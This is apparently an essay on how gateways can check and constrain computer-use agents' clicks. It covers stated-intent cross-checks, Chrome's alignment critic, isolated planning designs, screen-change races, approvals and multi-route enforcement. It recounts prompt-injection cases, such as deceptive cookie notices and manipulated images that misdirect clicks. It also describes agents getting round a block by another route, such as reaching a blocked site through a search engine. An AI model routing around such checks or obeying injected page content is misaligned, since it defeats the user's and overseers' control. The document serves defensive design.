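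hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's objection that developers should improve the page's own HTML and accessibility labels, which would also benefit people who use screen readers. The objection is fair, since a well-labelled form already contains much of what a typed operation would declare, but accessibility labels have no standard way to mark a button as irreversible. WebKit also objects that nobody can verify a tool's description. Accessibility labels have the same problem, because a button whose accessible name is "Cancel" could send the message.

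Even developers who declare tools often leave out behaviour labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 Model Context Protocol tools. All had the required name, description and argument schema, but only 325 (17.5%) had behaviour labels, and 7% of the descriptions mentioned any security restriction or guidance. So a gateway usually has the schema for a tool's arguments but has to work out the tool's risk itself.

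### Wrong and incomplete declarations

The WebMCP specification states, in a line that WebKit quotes, that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." A tool called `save_draft` could send the message. Perhaps more often, a developer will change what a tool does and forget to update its description, or will leave out a side effect, such as sending a copy to the recipient's manager.

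A declaration can also be accurate but too broad to be useful. An operation called `run_command(text)` has a name and a typed argument, but the argument can hold any command, so the gateway has the same problem as with text typed into a terminal. The same is true of an operation that accepts a database query. Narrow operations are easier to govern, but the application has to declare more of them.

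The gateway can rely on the arguments even when the site is dishonest, because they contain the information the agent is about to hand over. It can refuse to pass on a card number, whatever the tool's stated purpose. The gateway can't control what the site does afterwards with that information or with the user's account. For this reason, Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or isolation where a developer needs a guarantee that data won't leave.

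### The button beside the operation

Even when an application declares an operation, an agent can still click the button that performs it. The tutorial by freshman.tech describes WebMCP as a second interface to the same application, and the website for people stays as it was. If the gateway refuses `send_message` to the all-staff list, the agent may well open the mail program, fill in the same address and click "Send". It needn't be malicious to do this, since a capable agent is supposed to try another way after an error.

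A developer can close the gap by taking away the agent's mouse and keyboard control of that program, but the agent then can't do anything that lacks a declared operation, including attaching the report. The alternative, which Zhu and Wang propose, is to apply the same rule to the declared operation and the click. This requires the gateway to recognise that both have the same effect.

The application's developer is best placed to arrange that. In a well-organised mail program, the handler for "Send" and the declared operation call the same internal function, which has the recipient, the text and the attachment. A check in that function, like VeriSafe's wrapper, would cover both a click on "Send" and a call to the declared operation. Without the developer's help, the gateway must keep interpreting clicks.

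## Can the gateway rely on the agent's own explanation?

A gateway can also interpret clicks using the `intent` sentence that Google's Gemini 3.x models attach to every action, including key presses. This sentence is the agent's own account of why it is taking the action. For the sample click at (450, 120), Google gives the intent "Click the search box to type the destination."

The sentence contains two claims. The first is that a search box lies under the click, which the gateway can check with a hit test. The second is that the agent wants to type a destination there. The gateway needs to know this purpose to compare the click with the user's request, but no screenshot or accessibility tree shows it. The stated intent is even more useful for a key press, which has no position. If the agent presses Enter to "submit the search" while the focus is in a chat window, something has gone wrong.

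The intent doesn't affect where the click lands, though. Google's sample program prints the sentence and then clicks at the coordinates, whether or not they match. In an example from Google Cloud's developer guide, *Computer Use model and tool*, the model writes that a checkbox is at x = 95 and then clicks at x = 60. On the 1920-pixel-wide screen in the guide's sample code, those points are 67 pixels apart. Both may still be on the same checkbox or its label, so a gateway should look up what is at each point before it treats the difference as an error.

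### A sincere account of the wrong button

An agent bases its explanation and its click on the same reading of the screen. If it misreads the screen, it will sincerely describe the wrong button. The report for Maria shows which mistakes a comparison can catch:

| What happened | Stated intent | What the gateway finds | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | "Send the report to Maria" | "Send", with the colleague's address | They agree, and the click is right |
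| The click missed | "Send the report to Maria" | "Discard" | Mismatch |
| The agent took "Send" for a save button | "Save the draft" | "Send" | Mismatch |
| The agent picked the wrong Maria | "Send the report to Maria" | "Send", with a customer's address | They agree, and the click is wrong |
| The agent misunderstood the request | "Send the report to all staff" | "Send", with the all-staff list | They agree, but the intent conflicts with the request |

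A more detailed intent wouldn't necessarily reveal that the agent had picked the wrong Maria. If the gateway requires the recipient's full address and the agent copies it from the "To" field, the two will match no matter whose address it is. The comparison is useful only if the gateway gets the right address from another source, such as the user's request or the company directory.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how unequal the two results are as evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clicks are wrong. In 12 of them the agent describes the right control but misses it, and in the other 8 it accurately describes a control it shouldn't click. Suppose also that the comparison detects 90% of the misses and raises a false alarm on 2% of the 980 correct clicks:

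P(wrong | mismatch) = 10.8 ÷ (10.8 + 19.6) ≈ 36%
P(wrong | agreement) = 9.2 ÷ 969.6 ≈ 0.9%

A mismatch raises the chance of a wrong click from 2% to 36%, which justifies a pause. Agreement only lowers it from 2% to 0.9%, and the agent would defend nearly all the remaining errors. A gateway should therefore stop a click when there is a mismatch, but never skip another check because of agreement. The same rule is the safest way to use a classifier that reads the agent's reasoning, like the text channel that caught what the crop classifier missed.

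The gateway should also identify the target before it compares it with the stated intent, as Lee and colleagues' critic does.

An agent's report that it has finished deserves the same caution. Zhu and Wang's system records an effect only when the component that carried it out returns a matching receipt, so the agent's success message isn't enough. For an email, the receipt would be the mail server's confirmation, including the recipient's address.

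### Testing the cross-check

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) built a comparison of this kind into their agent. A program asks a vision model to find a control, and the model returns coordinates along with its reasoning. The model sometimes returned the coordinates for a later step, so a second model compares the reasoning with the original instruction. If they conflict, the program gets "FAIL" instead of coordinates.

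They also tested two checks against the page itself. One compares the instruction and the proposed coordinates with the DOM, and the other has a model from a different vendor look at the screenshot. They counted false alarms on 17 harmless tasks, running each up to five times, and counted missed attacks in 10 runs with a deceptive cookie notice. They used a different version of the notice for each check.

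| Check | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Deceptive notices caught |
|---|---|---|
| Against the DOM | 4 of 17 | 6 of 10 |
| Against the screenshot | 3 of 17 | 5 of 10 |

These samples are small, but the check missed about half of the attacks and disrupted a fifth of ordinary tasks, so a gateway can't rely on it much by itself. Genuine cookie notices caused nearly all the false alarms.

Another of their tests shows why agreement is weak evidence. The program was looking for a database of natural products, but a manipulated image led the vision model to a link for a single drug. The model explained that this drug counted as a natural product. The explanation fitted both the instruction and the link, so the click passed the checks.

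### Chrome's critic

A judge that reads the whole page is exposed to the same misleading content as the agent, so Chrome gives its judge no unfiltered web content. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design as of December 2025. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action. The judge, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, then uses the user's goal and metadata about the action to decide whether the action serves that goal.

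If the critic vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model, but its task is also simpler, since it only has to approve or reject each action.

This should work well when the action is out of place. If the user wants a T-shirt and a product review leads the agent to open the user's mail, the critic can detect the conflict without reading the review. An email to the wrong Maria is harder to catch, because "Click Send in the mail program" fits the goal of emailing a report to Maria, whichever Maria is in the recipient field. The critic could catch the mistake only if the metadata included the recipient's address and the critic had the correct address to compare it with. Parker doesn't list the metadata's contents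 or give error rates.

The source of the description matters as much as its length. If the planning model writes it, a misled planner can describe a harmful click as harmless. Any button name in the description is text written by the page's author. A gateway that copies this design should build the description itself from the hit test and the fields around the control, and keep it to short entries such as role, name, site and recipient. Each extra field lets the critic check more but also gives the page more room to mislead it.

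Chrome applies the same isolation to websites. A variant of the critic checks whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent may open it, and the agent may click and type only on relevant sites. The browser can always identify which site a click goes to, so this rule doesn't depend on interpreting a button. It would keep an agent that is buying a T-shirt out of the mail program, but it can't distinguish between recipients once the mail program is allowed.

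### A plan written before anyone looks

Foerster and colleagues go further and settle the purpose of every click before any model sees the screen. A planning model gets the user's request and writes a complete program. A second model looks at the screen and answers the program's questions, but it can't add steps. For the report to Maria, the program might do the following:

1. Ask whether the mail program is open, and open it if it isn't.
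2. Find "New message" and click it.
3. Find the recipient field and type Maria's address.
4. Attach the report.
5. Find "Send" and click it.
6. Ask whether the message window has closed, and try another description of the button if it hasn't.

Text on a page can't insert a step that forwards the report to a stranger, because the program was finished before the page appeared. A person or a gateway can also inspect the whole program before it runs. The planning model never receives a screenshot, so a company can use a commercial model for planning and keep its screenshots on its own computers.

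The programs are long, however, because the planner has to prepare for situations it can't see, so few people would read one carefully before approving an email. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, they averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches on a benchmark where agents call declared tools.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a large model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures allow the protected agent several attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds:

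| Model and tasks | Unprotected, one attempt | Protected, one attempt | Protected, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 109 tasks it had already solved | 100% | 28.4% | 56.9% (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on all 369 tasks | 24.4% | 22.0% | 29.0% (three attempts) |

On one attempt, the small model does slightly worse with the plan than without it. The small model's three scores all include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default. The first row probably exaggerates the large model's loss, since an unprotected agent wouldn't have solved all 109 tasks again on a second run. But the single-attempt figures are the relevant ones for a mail program, because a failed attempt may already have sent a message.

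The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Adding both checks against the page raised this to 6.57 times. Success depended mostly on the planner. On a set of 17 tasks, the best of nine planning models solved 12 within five attempts, and the two weakest solved 4.

Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If the user writes "do what Maria asks in her last email", the steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read. Even with a fixed plan, what appears on the screen influences which of the prepared branches the program takes.

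A fixed purpose doesn't guarantee the right target either. Choudhary and colleagues tested the design on a forum, where the program specified the upvote button of one post. Misleading content on the page caused a downvote on a different post in four of five runs. The program didn't change in any of them, so a gateway that only compared the program with the user's request would have found nothing wrong.

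### One action at a time, behind a mask

Choudhary and colleagues' own system, Secure-CUA, protects the choice of action and the search for its target. It also plans only one action at a time, so the planner can respond to the current screen. Each step works like this:

1. The software covers every untrusted part of the page, such as reviews and advertisements, with a numbered box. It removes the same parts from the accessibility tree.
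2. A planning model reads the user's request and the masked page, then writes a short program for the next action. This program is the action transaction.
3. The software runs the program. If the program asks about a covered region, an isolated model sees that region and answers in a form the program has already fixed, such as yes or no, a number or a piece of text.
4. The program produces one action, such as typing into a named field. Another model finds the field on the masked page, without seeing the text to be typed.
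5. The software checks that the target suits the action, inserts the text and carries out the action.

Suppose the agent has opened Maria's contact card, and the card is covered region 4. A transaction might look like this:

```
colleague = query(4, "Does the address end in @company.example?", bool)
address = query(4, "What is the full email address?", str)

if colleague:
    emit(Type("the To field of the new message", address))
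else:
    emit(NoOp("This contact is not a colleague"))
```

The planning model writes all of this before the card is read. The card's contents can select one of the two branches and supply the text to be typed, but they can't change the field or replace typing with another action. A card listing two addresses could still put a second recipient in the field, because Secure-CUA doesn't check that a free-text answer is a single address. If the card belongs to the customer, the program types nothing. Without the first question, it would have typed the customer's address as instructed, so the design still depends on the planner including that question. It also depends on the isolated model answering correctly, which Secure-CUA can't guarantee, although it restricts the form of the answer.

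A transaction is better evidence for a gateway than an `intent` string, because an agent can write one thing in an `intent` field and do another. A transaction specifies the action, the target and the permitted use of any text from the page, and the software enforces all three.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, five times with each of three models:

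| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 55.12% | About 141 seconds |
| Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 426 seconds |
| Whole-task plan by Foerster and colleagues | 13.17% | 408 seconds |

Secure-CUA kept 97% of the unprotected agent's success rate and used 10.3% more tokens, but took three times as long. The 97% is an average, and results differed widely between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with Secure-CUA on all four websites, by as much as 20.4 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points on one. The whole-task plan's low score comes from a rival team's test, but it is close to the 15.0% that Foerster and colleagues measured in single attempts at the OSWorld tasks that a program can score.

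Only 19.6% of the transactions included a question about a covered region, so for about four steps in five the agent could choose its next action without reading any untrusted content. This is encouraging for gateways designed to limit what an agent sees.

All these runs used harmless pages, so they measure how the protection affects ordinary use, not how many attacks it stops. The case for its security is a proof that rests on two demanding assumptions. The first is that the software has covered everything an attacker could control. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the rules for this by hand, with 231 entries for four websites, and nobody has written such rules for most of the web. They also trust the application's developer, so their rules would leave uncovered a "Cancel" button that submits a form.

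The second assumption is that the model finds the right control on the masked page. Masking removes content that might misdirect it, but an agent can click the wrong toolbar icon even without being misdirected. A gateway would still need a hit test to catch that error.

### Giving a click a meaning

Foerster and colleagues started from CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that call declared tools. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, so a rule can stop an email that would send a confidential document to an unauthorised recipient. Such a rule works because the email tool takes a recipient and a text as arguments. `click` takes neither, so Foerster and colleagues left these rules out of their design and call extending them to computer use an open research question.

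One of their suggestions is to have the planner annotate each click with its intended meaning. Their programs already attach a phrase to many clicks, such as "Open Chromium". A more precise annotation could name the effect and its details:

```
click(send_button,
      effect = "send_message",
      recipient = "maria@company.example")
```

A gateway could apply a rule about recipients to this line, much as it would to a declared operation. Unlike Gemini's `intent`, the annotation is written before the planner sees the screen, so no page can have influenced it. But it only describes what the click should do. Before allowing the click, the gateway would have to confirm that the button under it is "Send" and that the "To" field contains the address in the annotation.

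If the user wrote only "Maria", the planner doesn't have her address and has to leave a gap for the program to fill from the screen. The gateway can record that the address came from the screen. A rule could then allow a message without a pause if the user supplied the address, and require the gateway to ask a person first if the address came from a page.

They also suggest that websites publish which actions an agent may take. They point to ceLLMate, which applies rules to the requests a browser sends, for example to limit the amount of a purchase. Clicking "Send" in a web mail program produces such a request, which includes the recipient, information missing from the click itself. But a rule can use that information only if someone has described what the site's requests mean, and usually it is the site's developer who knows.

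## What if the screen changes after the check, or the agent uses another route?

A gateway can work out exactly what a click will do and still fail to control the effect, because the screen may change before the click lands or the agent may get the same result by a route the gateway doesn't check.

### Six seconds on a live screen

An agent chooses its click from a screenshot, and the program on the screen keeps running while the model decides. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A gateway's checks lengthen this gap. The crop classifier by Liu and colleagues adds almost no delay, but the critic by Lee and colleagues added about 9 seconds to an average step, and a person who has to approve the click may be away.

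Suppose an agent wants to delete a newsletter in the third row of an inbox. It takes a screenshot and decides to click the bin icon at the right-hand end of that row, at (1300, 220). Before it clicks, a new message arrives at the top and every other message moves down one row. The third row now holds a message from Maria, so the click deletes that instead. If new messages arrive at random, once a minute on average, the chance of one arriving in the 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click is 1 − e^(−6.51/60) ≈ 10%.

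Computer security calls a change between the check and the action a "time of check to time of use" problem. It can happen without an attacker. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the article link that an agent was about to click.

Browsers already defend people against clickjacking, in which a page tricks someone into clicking a control they can't properly see. Sites can stop other sites from embedding their pages, and Firefox keeps the install button in some prompts inactive for a moment after the prompt appears. That delay gives a person time to notice the prompt, but it won't stop a click that an agent chose six seconds earlier.

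### Looking again just before the click

The simplest defence is to repeat the hit test immediately before clicking, as OpenAI's parcel-pickup driver does for its one permitted control. The gateway has to compare the sender and subject of the row containing the button, as well as the button's role and name, because the inbox has a "Delete" button at (1300, 220) both before and after the new message arrives.

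The agent can instead act on an element reference, which identifies a control in the page whatever its position. A reference to the newsletter's bin icon still identifies that icon after it moves down the list. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. The seven agents that clicked at coordinates failed every case in which the layout changed, while the three that used element references passed them all.

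A reference to an element can stay valid while its meaning changes, because some programs reuse the same element for a different message when a list updates. A script can also use a reference to activate a button that is covered by a dialog. If the dialog reads "This address is outside your company", the agent has bypassed a warning that would have blocked an ordinary click.

All ten agents failed when the control stayed in place but the information on the page changed. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 when it clicked "Buy". The button was still the right one, so a gateway would have had to read the price again to catch this.

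Comparing pictures can detect some of these changes without access to the page. Xu's software takes a new screenshot before each click and compares it with the one the agent used, in three ways:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click, using a standard measure of structural similarity. Identical squares score 1, and it stops the click below 0.92.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
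3. It looks for new windows with titles such as "security" or "warning".

The second comparison is useful in the inbox. After the list moves, the square around the bin icon may look the same because it contains only bin icons, but the text of the messages elsewhere on the screen will have changed.

Jiang and colleagues monitor the page itself. When the agent observes the page, their software starts recording added and removed elements and changes to text, attributes, and sizes. If the record is still empty when the agent is ready to act, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user.

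| Defence | Test | Result | False stops | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's screen comparison | 180 trials with a visible change | Stopped all 180 | 0 in 30 ordinary trials | Under 0.1 s |
| Xu's screen comparison | 45 trials with an invisible change to the page | Stopped 1, because of an unrelated animation | – | Under 0.1 s |
| Jiang and colleagues' page monitor | 14 cases, run 10 times each | No wrong actions | Not measured | Under 0.05 s |

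Both defences are fast, but neither test shows that they would be tolerable in daily use. On a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels, 0.2% is 2,592 pixels, about the area of a large icon, so one late-loading picture could stop a click. Thirty trials are also too few to rule out a disruptive false-alarm rate. A check that wrongly stopped 5% of clicks would have a 21% chance of raising no false alarms in 30 trials, and by Abrich's earlier calculation it would interrupt 72% of 25-step tasks.

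Jiang and colleagues counted wrong actions but not finished tasks, so a gateway that refused every click would have matched their result. They acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses. Still, their test does rule out the simpler remedy of telling the agent in its instructions to watch for page updates, which made no measurable difference.

The monitor can also miss a change to the mail program's "To" field, because the browser function that reports changed elements doesn't report new contents in a text field when a script sets them directly. A gateway should therefore read the field itself just before the click on "Send".

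About 0.13 seconds remained between the monitor's final check and the click. In the inbox, a gap that short would reduce the chance of a badly timed message from 10% to about 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest two browser features that could remove the remaining risk, though browsers offered neither in March 2026. One would briefly freeze part of a page, and the other would let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as "only if this element is still here with this label".

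The gateway should run slow checks first and quick ones last. If a second model takes nine seconds to examine the screen, the screen may have changed by the time the model approves the click, so the gateway needs to repeat the hit test and reread the important fields afterwards. It needs to do the same after a person approves a click.

### Approvals that outlive their reasons

An approval covers the situation in which the person gave it. OpenAI tells developers who use its Decisions interface to discard the model's choices when the page changes. A gateway that treated approvals this strictly would need a new one whenever an advertisement refreshed. A more practical gateway would store each approval with the facts it depends on. For the report to Maria, these are the draft, the recipient's address, the text and a fingerprint of the attachment. The approval lapses if any of them changes, but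 not if a new message arrives in the inbox behind the draft.

Some of the relevant facts may not be on the page. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. If the company then blocks the supplier, the invoice looks the same but the approval should no longer count. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the data, the current version of the plan and a single execution. The execution uses up the approval before it changes anything, so if the program crashes halfway, it can't use the same approval to pay again.

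Such failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three agent products, all covering flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

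Checking each fact separately can also go wrong. Suppose a manager approves sending version 7 of a report. The report changes to version 8, and the manager approves that as well but later withdraws the second approval. A careless gateway looks for an approval that is still valid and finds the first. It then looks for an approval that names the current version and finds the second. It sends version 8, which nobody currently approves. If J stands for an approval and c for a condition, the two rules differ only in their order:

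careless: for every c there is some J that meets it (∀c ∃J)
correct: there is one J that meets every c (∃J ∀c)

Even if a gateway applies the correct rule, the manager may withdraw the approval before the gateway clicks. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service that makes the change also check the approval, in one indivisible operation. A mail server would treat "send this draft if it is still version 7 and the approval for version 7 is still valid" as one step. If a separate service keeps the approvals, it can issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the mail server uses up as it sends the message.

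In one test, agents fixed bugs in software and then tried to publish the result after the owner had withdrawn permission. The service accepted all 12 publications when it checked only that the software hadn't changed, and none when it also checked the approval. In other tasks, all five models mostly went ahead when they weren't notified of such a change, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it.

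The full check added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds, so speed is no obstacle. But the service's owner has to build the check in, list every fact that an approval depends on, and make sure that no change can bypass it.

### Batches and scripts

A batch of actions makes the timing problem worse because the model chooses the later actions from a screenshot taken before the earlier ones run. For example, if the model sends the gateway one call to click "New message", type Maria's address, type the text and click "Send", it has chosen the last click before the message window exists.

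OpenAI's guide tells developers to stop a batch before the first action that needs confirmation. In this example, the first three actions would run and the gateway would pause before "Send". If the person refuses, the program has to tell the model which actions have already run, or the model may start a second draft.

A rule that cancels an action whenever the page has changed doesn't work inside a batch of actions, because the agent's own clicks can change the page, for example by opening a message window. The gateway has to take a new reference picture after each action and compare the page with that instead of with what the model saw. It therefore also needs to check that the previous action had the expected result. Short batches are safer because the model sees the page more often, but they require more calls to the model.

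The scripts that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra go further than a batch, because the contents of the page may determine what a script does. One might contain these lines:

```
for address in read_addresses():
    fill("To", address)
    click("Send")
```

A person can't tell from reading the script how many messages it will send or to whom. One of OpenAI's samples asks a person to approve each script before it runs, which OpenAI describes as a conservative demonstration. Here, that person would approve a loop without seeing any of the addresses.

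OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the helpers that a script calls and in the environment that runs it. A helper for clicking could work like this:

```
def click(x, y):
    before = (hit_test(x, y), message_fields())
    if needs_approval(before):
        ask_person(before)          # stops here if the person refuses
    if (hit_test(x, y), message_fields()) != before:
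        raise PageChanged
    mouse.click(x, y)
```

Each time the loop reaches "Send", the helper reads the current recipient and pauses. After the person answers, it reads everything again, so an approval for Maria can't apply to an address that has since replaced hers. The helper would pause 20 times for 20 addresses, unless it collected the list first and asked once.

The helper protects nothing if the script can control the mouse without it. In OpenAI's desktop integration, the developer gives scripts PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard directly. To prevent this, a separate process that accepts only checked requests has to control the real mouse. Hiding the library from the script isn't enough, as restricted global variables in Python aren't a security boundary, OpenAI warns. The developer must also keep the script away from files and websites it doesn't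 need, since Python can delete a file or contact a server without clicking anything.

The 30-second limit in OpenAI's sample only restricts how long the calling program waits for a script's result. The script may keep clicking after that, so the environment that runs it needs its own time limit.

A script can find the button called "Send" and click it within milliseconds, without calling a model in between. This leaves little time for the screen to change, but the model may have decided to send the message much earlier.

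### One effect, many routes

A declared operation and the button beside it have the same effect, and an agent can often produce that effect in other ways. It might send the report by pressing Ctrl+Enter, running a mail command in a terminal or sending a request straight to the mail server.

In a preliminary test reported in *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent's `navigate` command from opening the website Hacker News. The agent switched routes by searching for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

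CSAgent applies its policies to commands and declared tools as well as to taps. Zhu and Wang also ask whether every route to an effect passes through a check, and whether permission for one route can leak to another. Their reference system covers 12 kinds of effect, such as sending a message, deleting a document or granting access. Each is available through five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. The interfaces are the graphical interface, the command line, a programming interface, a script and a Model Context Protocol server.

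They draw the routes as a graph that runs from each entry point, through a shared checkpoint, to the place where the effect becomes permanent. To test whether every route passes through the checkpoint, their software removes it from the graph. If any entry point can still reach its effect, a route bypasses the check, and the software rejects the whole configuration.

When an agent wants to act, the system works in four stages:

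1. **Normalisation:** The route's translator, called a normaliser, turns the action into a description of its effect with ten fixed fields. A click on "Send" and a mail command produce the same description if they would have the same effect.
2. **Ticket:** The system checks the description against the user's permissions and the agent's earlier actions. If it allows the action, it issues a ticket that records the description, the route and the current state of the data.
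3. **Second check:** Just before the effect takes place, the system translates the action again and compares the result with the ticket. It refuses if the recipient, the data, the permission or the route has changed. Otherwise the effect takes place and uses up the ticket in the same step.
4. **Receipt:** The component that carried out the effect returns a record of what it did.

The ticket names a route because two routes can differ in ways the description doesn't capture. For example, a mail command might add a signature or save a copy when the "Send" button doesn't. If the agent gets a ticket for the button and then tries to use it on the command line, the system cancels the ticket and the agent has to apply again. The policy decision will probably be the same, but the new ticket will be based on a fresh translation and current data.

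If no receipt arrives, the system reports the outcome as unknown rather than failed. An email server, for example, may have sent the message before the connection broke, and an agent that assumed the send had failed would send Maria the report twice. All tickets for the same request therefore share an identifier, and the system lets only one of them take effect, even if the agent switches to another route.

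### What the 3,464 traces establish

Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of their software, which produced 3,464 traces. Every trace had the expected outcome: 960 permitted effects, 2,312 refusals, and 192 effects that took place after the agent had changed route and obtained a new ticket. They also worked out how simpler designs would have handled the same scenarios:

| Checks in place | Scenarios handled correctly |
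|---|---|
| Only on the graphical interface | 576 of 1,732 (33.3%) |
| One shared policy for all routes | 1,440 of 1,732 (83.1%) |
| Shared policy, route-bound tickets, second check and history of actions | 1,732 of 1,732 (100%) |

The shared policy missed 96 cases in which the agent switched routes, 96 in which the data changed after approval, and 100 in which the agent read confidential material and then sent it outside. The percentages depend entirely on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang included, so they don't predict how often a real agent would get past each design.

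In the mutation tests, Zhu and Wang deliberately introduced faults to see whether the system's checks would detect them. The software rejected all 24 faulty inventories, some with a missing route and some with a bypass. It also rejected all 720 faulty translations, 12 for each of the 60 routes. Of each 12, ten each left out a different field, one named the wrong handler or command, and one gave the wrong kind of action. A separate checker found all 26 falsified traces. These results show that the software enforces its own rules consistently, but not that the rules fit a real computer.

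The guarantees cover only registered routes. If an administrator forgets to register a mail command, the agent can use it without a ticket and without violating the proof. The guarantees also rely on correct normalisers. A normaliser that fills in every field but reads the wrong address would pass the tests for missing fields.

The normalisers in the reference system also take structured input. For the graphical interface, they receive a registered handler and a completed form, not a click at (648, 108), so the gateway still has to work out which handler the click will trigger. They don't interpret free-form shell commands either. Zhu and Wang advise developers to offer a few fixed operations instead of an open shell, or to leave the shell outside the system. If the shell is left outside, an agent confined by these rules shouldn't have access to it.

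No one has shown the system working inside a real agent, either. Zhu and Wang audited the public source code of two agent projects, WeaveBench and Magentic-UI, and of a system for managing permissions. They found suitable places to connect their checks and built adapters for actions in the two projects' formats, but they didn't integrate anything into the projects. They have kept their code and traces private.

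### Checking the request instead of the click

The gateway has far fewer routes to cover if it checks closer to the effect. In a web mail program, clicking "Send" and pressing Ctrl+Enter both send a request to the mail server. ceLLMate, a Chrome extension by Meng and colleagues, checks requests of this kind. It can identify a particular request to GitLab, a site for software projects, as adding a new access key, whether the agent got there by clicking, typing or searching.

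Checking the request also helps with timing. The handler has already run, so the request contains the recipient as it was at that moment. If a list moves before the click and the agent selects the wrong message, the gateway can still catch the mistake by reading the identifier of the message the program is about to delete, provided it knows which message the user meant.

Meng and colleagues propose that a website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions so that the gateway can tell what each request means. Developers or administrators also write policies, and a language model selects the ones that suit the user's task and fills them in. The best models did this correctly in over 94% of cases. Checking the requests added between 7.25% and 15% to the time taken.

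The sitemap is the weak point, because most sites don't have one. The system also assumes that the agent stays inside web pages and can't change browser settings, open developer tools or read local files. It doesn't track where data came from, so it could allow an email to a permitted address even if the text came from the salary folder.

Refusing a request can leave the page showing something different from what the server has. Some mail programs show "Message sent" before the server has answered, so the gateway has to tell the agent that the message didn't go out. A shared document may send a request every few letters, and blocking one could leave the author and the readers with different versions.

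A service can check a request when it arrives. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes such a check for pages on which a user gives an app access to an account. Before the agent starts, a program extracts the permitted app and account from the user's task, using fixed patterns and no text from any page. When the agent clicks "Approve", the server compares the pending request with the permitted app and account and refuses it if either differs. The server also requires the permissions in the request to match those it displayed, but it doesn't check whether the user's task called for them. If the task doesn't name both the app and the account, the request is refused, so users have to be more explicit than most people are.

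| Where the check takes place | Available there | Missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Labels and fields as a person would see them | Hidden addresses, and anything the agent does by another route |
| Network | The data leaving the browser, whichever control the agent used | The meaning of unmapped requests, and effects on local files |
| Service | The current data, and often the approval | The rest of the agent's task, and anything it does elsewhere |

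A check on the incoming request can still miss what the service does next. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the database has a rule that automatically adds a notification when an invoice's status changes. The agent asks for one change, and the database makes two. EffectMatch compares the approved changes, A, with the actual ones, E:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}
E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid, new notification about 4711}

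Because E and A differ, it rejects the result. If it can't confirm that it has found every change, it treats the outcome as undetermined and stops the steps that depend on it. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect one the researchers had introduced.

This works well for a database that can hold changes back until the comparison is complete, but less well for emailing the report to Maria. Once the mail server has passed the message on, EffectMatch could detect a wrong recipient and stop the agent's next step, but it couldn't take the message back.

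## Which actions do vendors hand back to a person?

No check can recall a message after it reaches the wrong person, so the companies that offer computer-use agents want a person involved before certain actions. The person either approves an action that the agent then carries out (confirmation) or does the step with their own mouse and keyboard (takeover). Several companies publish lists of these actions, and as of late 2026 the lists differ a good deal. For example, OpenAI's rules for developers let an agent make a payment once the user confirms it, while Anthropic prohibits its browser agent from buying anything.

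### Severity and reversibility

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for its early browser agent Operator, explains how OpenAI drew up such a list. Its staff sorted the tasks users might set, and the actions within each task, by how much harm a mistake could do to the user or others and how easily someone could undo it. In their example, a user asks for a new pair of shoes, and the agent searches, goes to the checkout page and completes the purchase. Only completing the purchase can leave the user with the wrong shoes, so the safeguard belongs at that step.

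A rough calculation shows why both severity and reversibility matter. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, d the chance that a person who is asked will notice, L the cost of the mistake after any attempt to undo it, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose one action in 100 is wrong, people catch half of the mistakes when asked, and each question takes 10 seconds. If the agent misnames a file and fixing it takes two minutes, asking saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6 seconds, less than the question takes. If the agent wrongly sends a report to a customer and the apologies take a working day, or 28,800 seconds, asking saves an average of 144 seconds. These numbers are invented, but the two results are so far apart that more accurate numbers would hardly change the answer.
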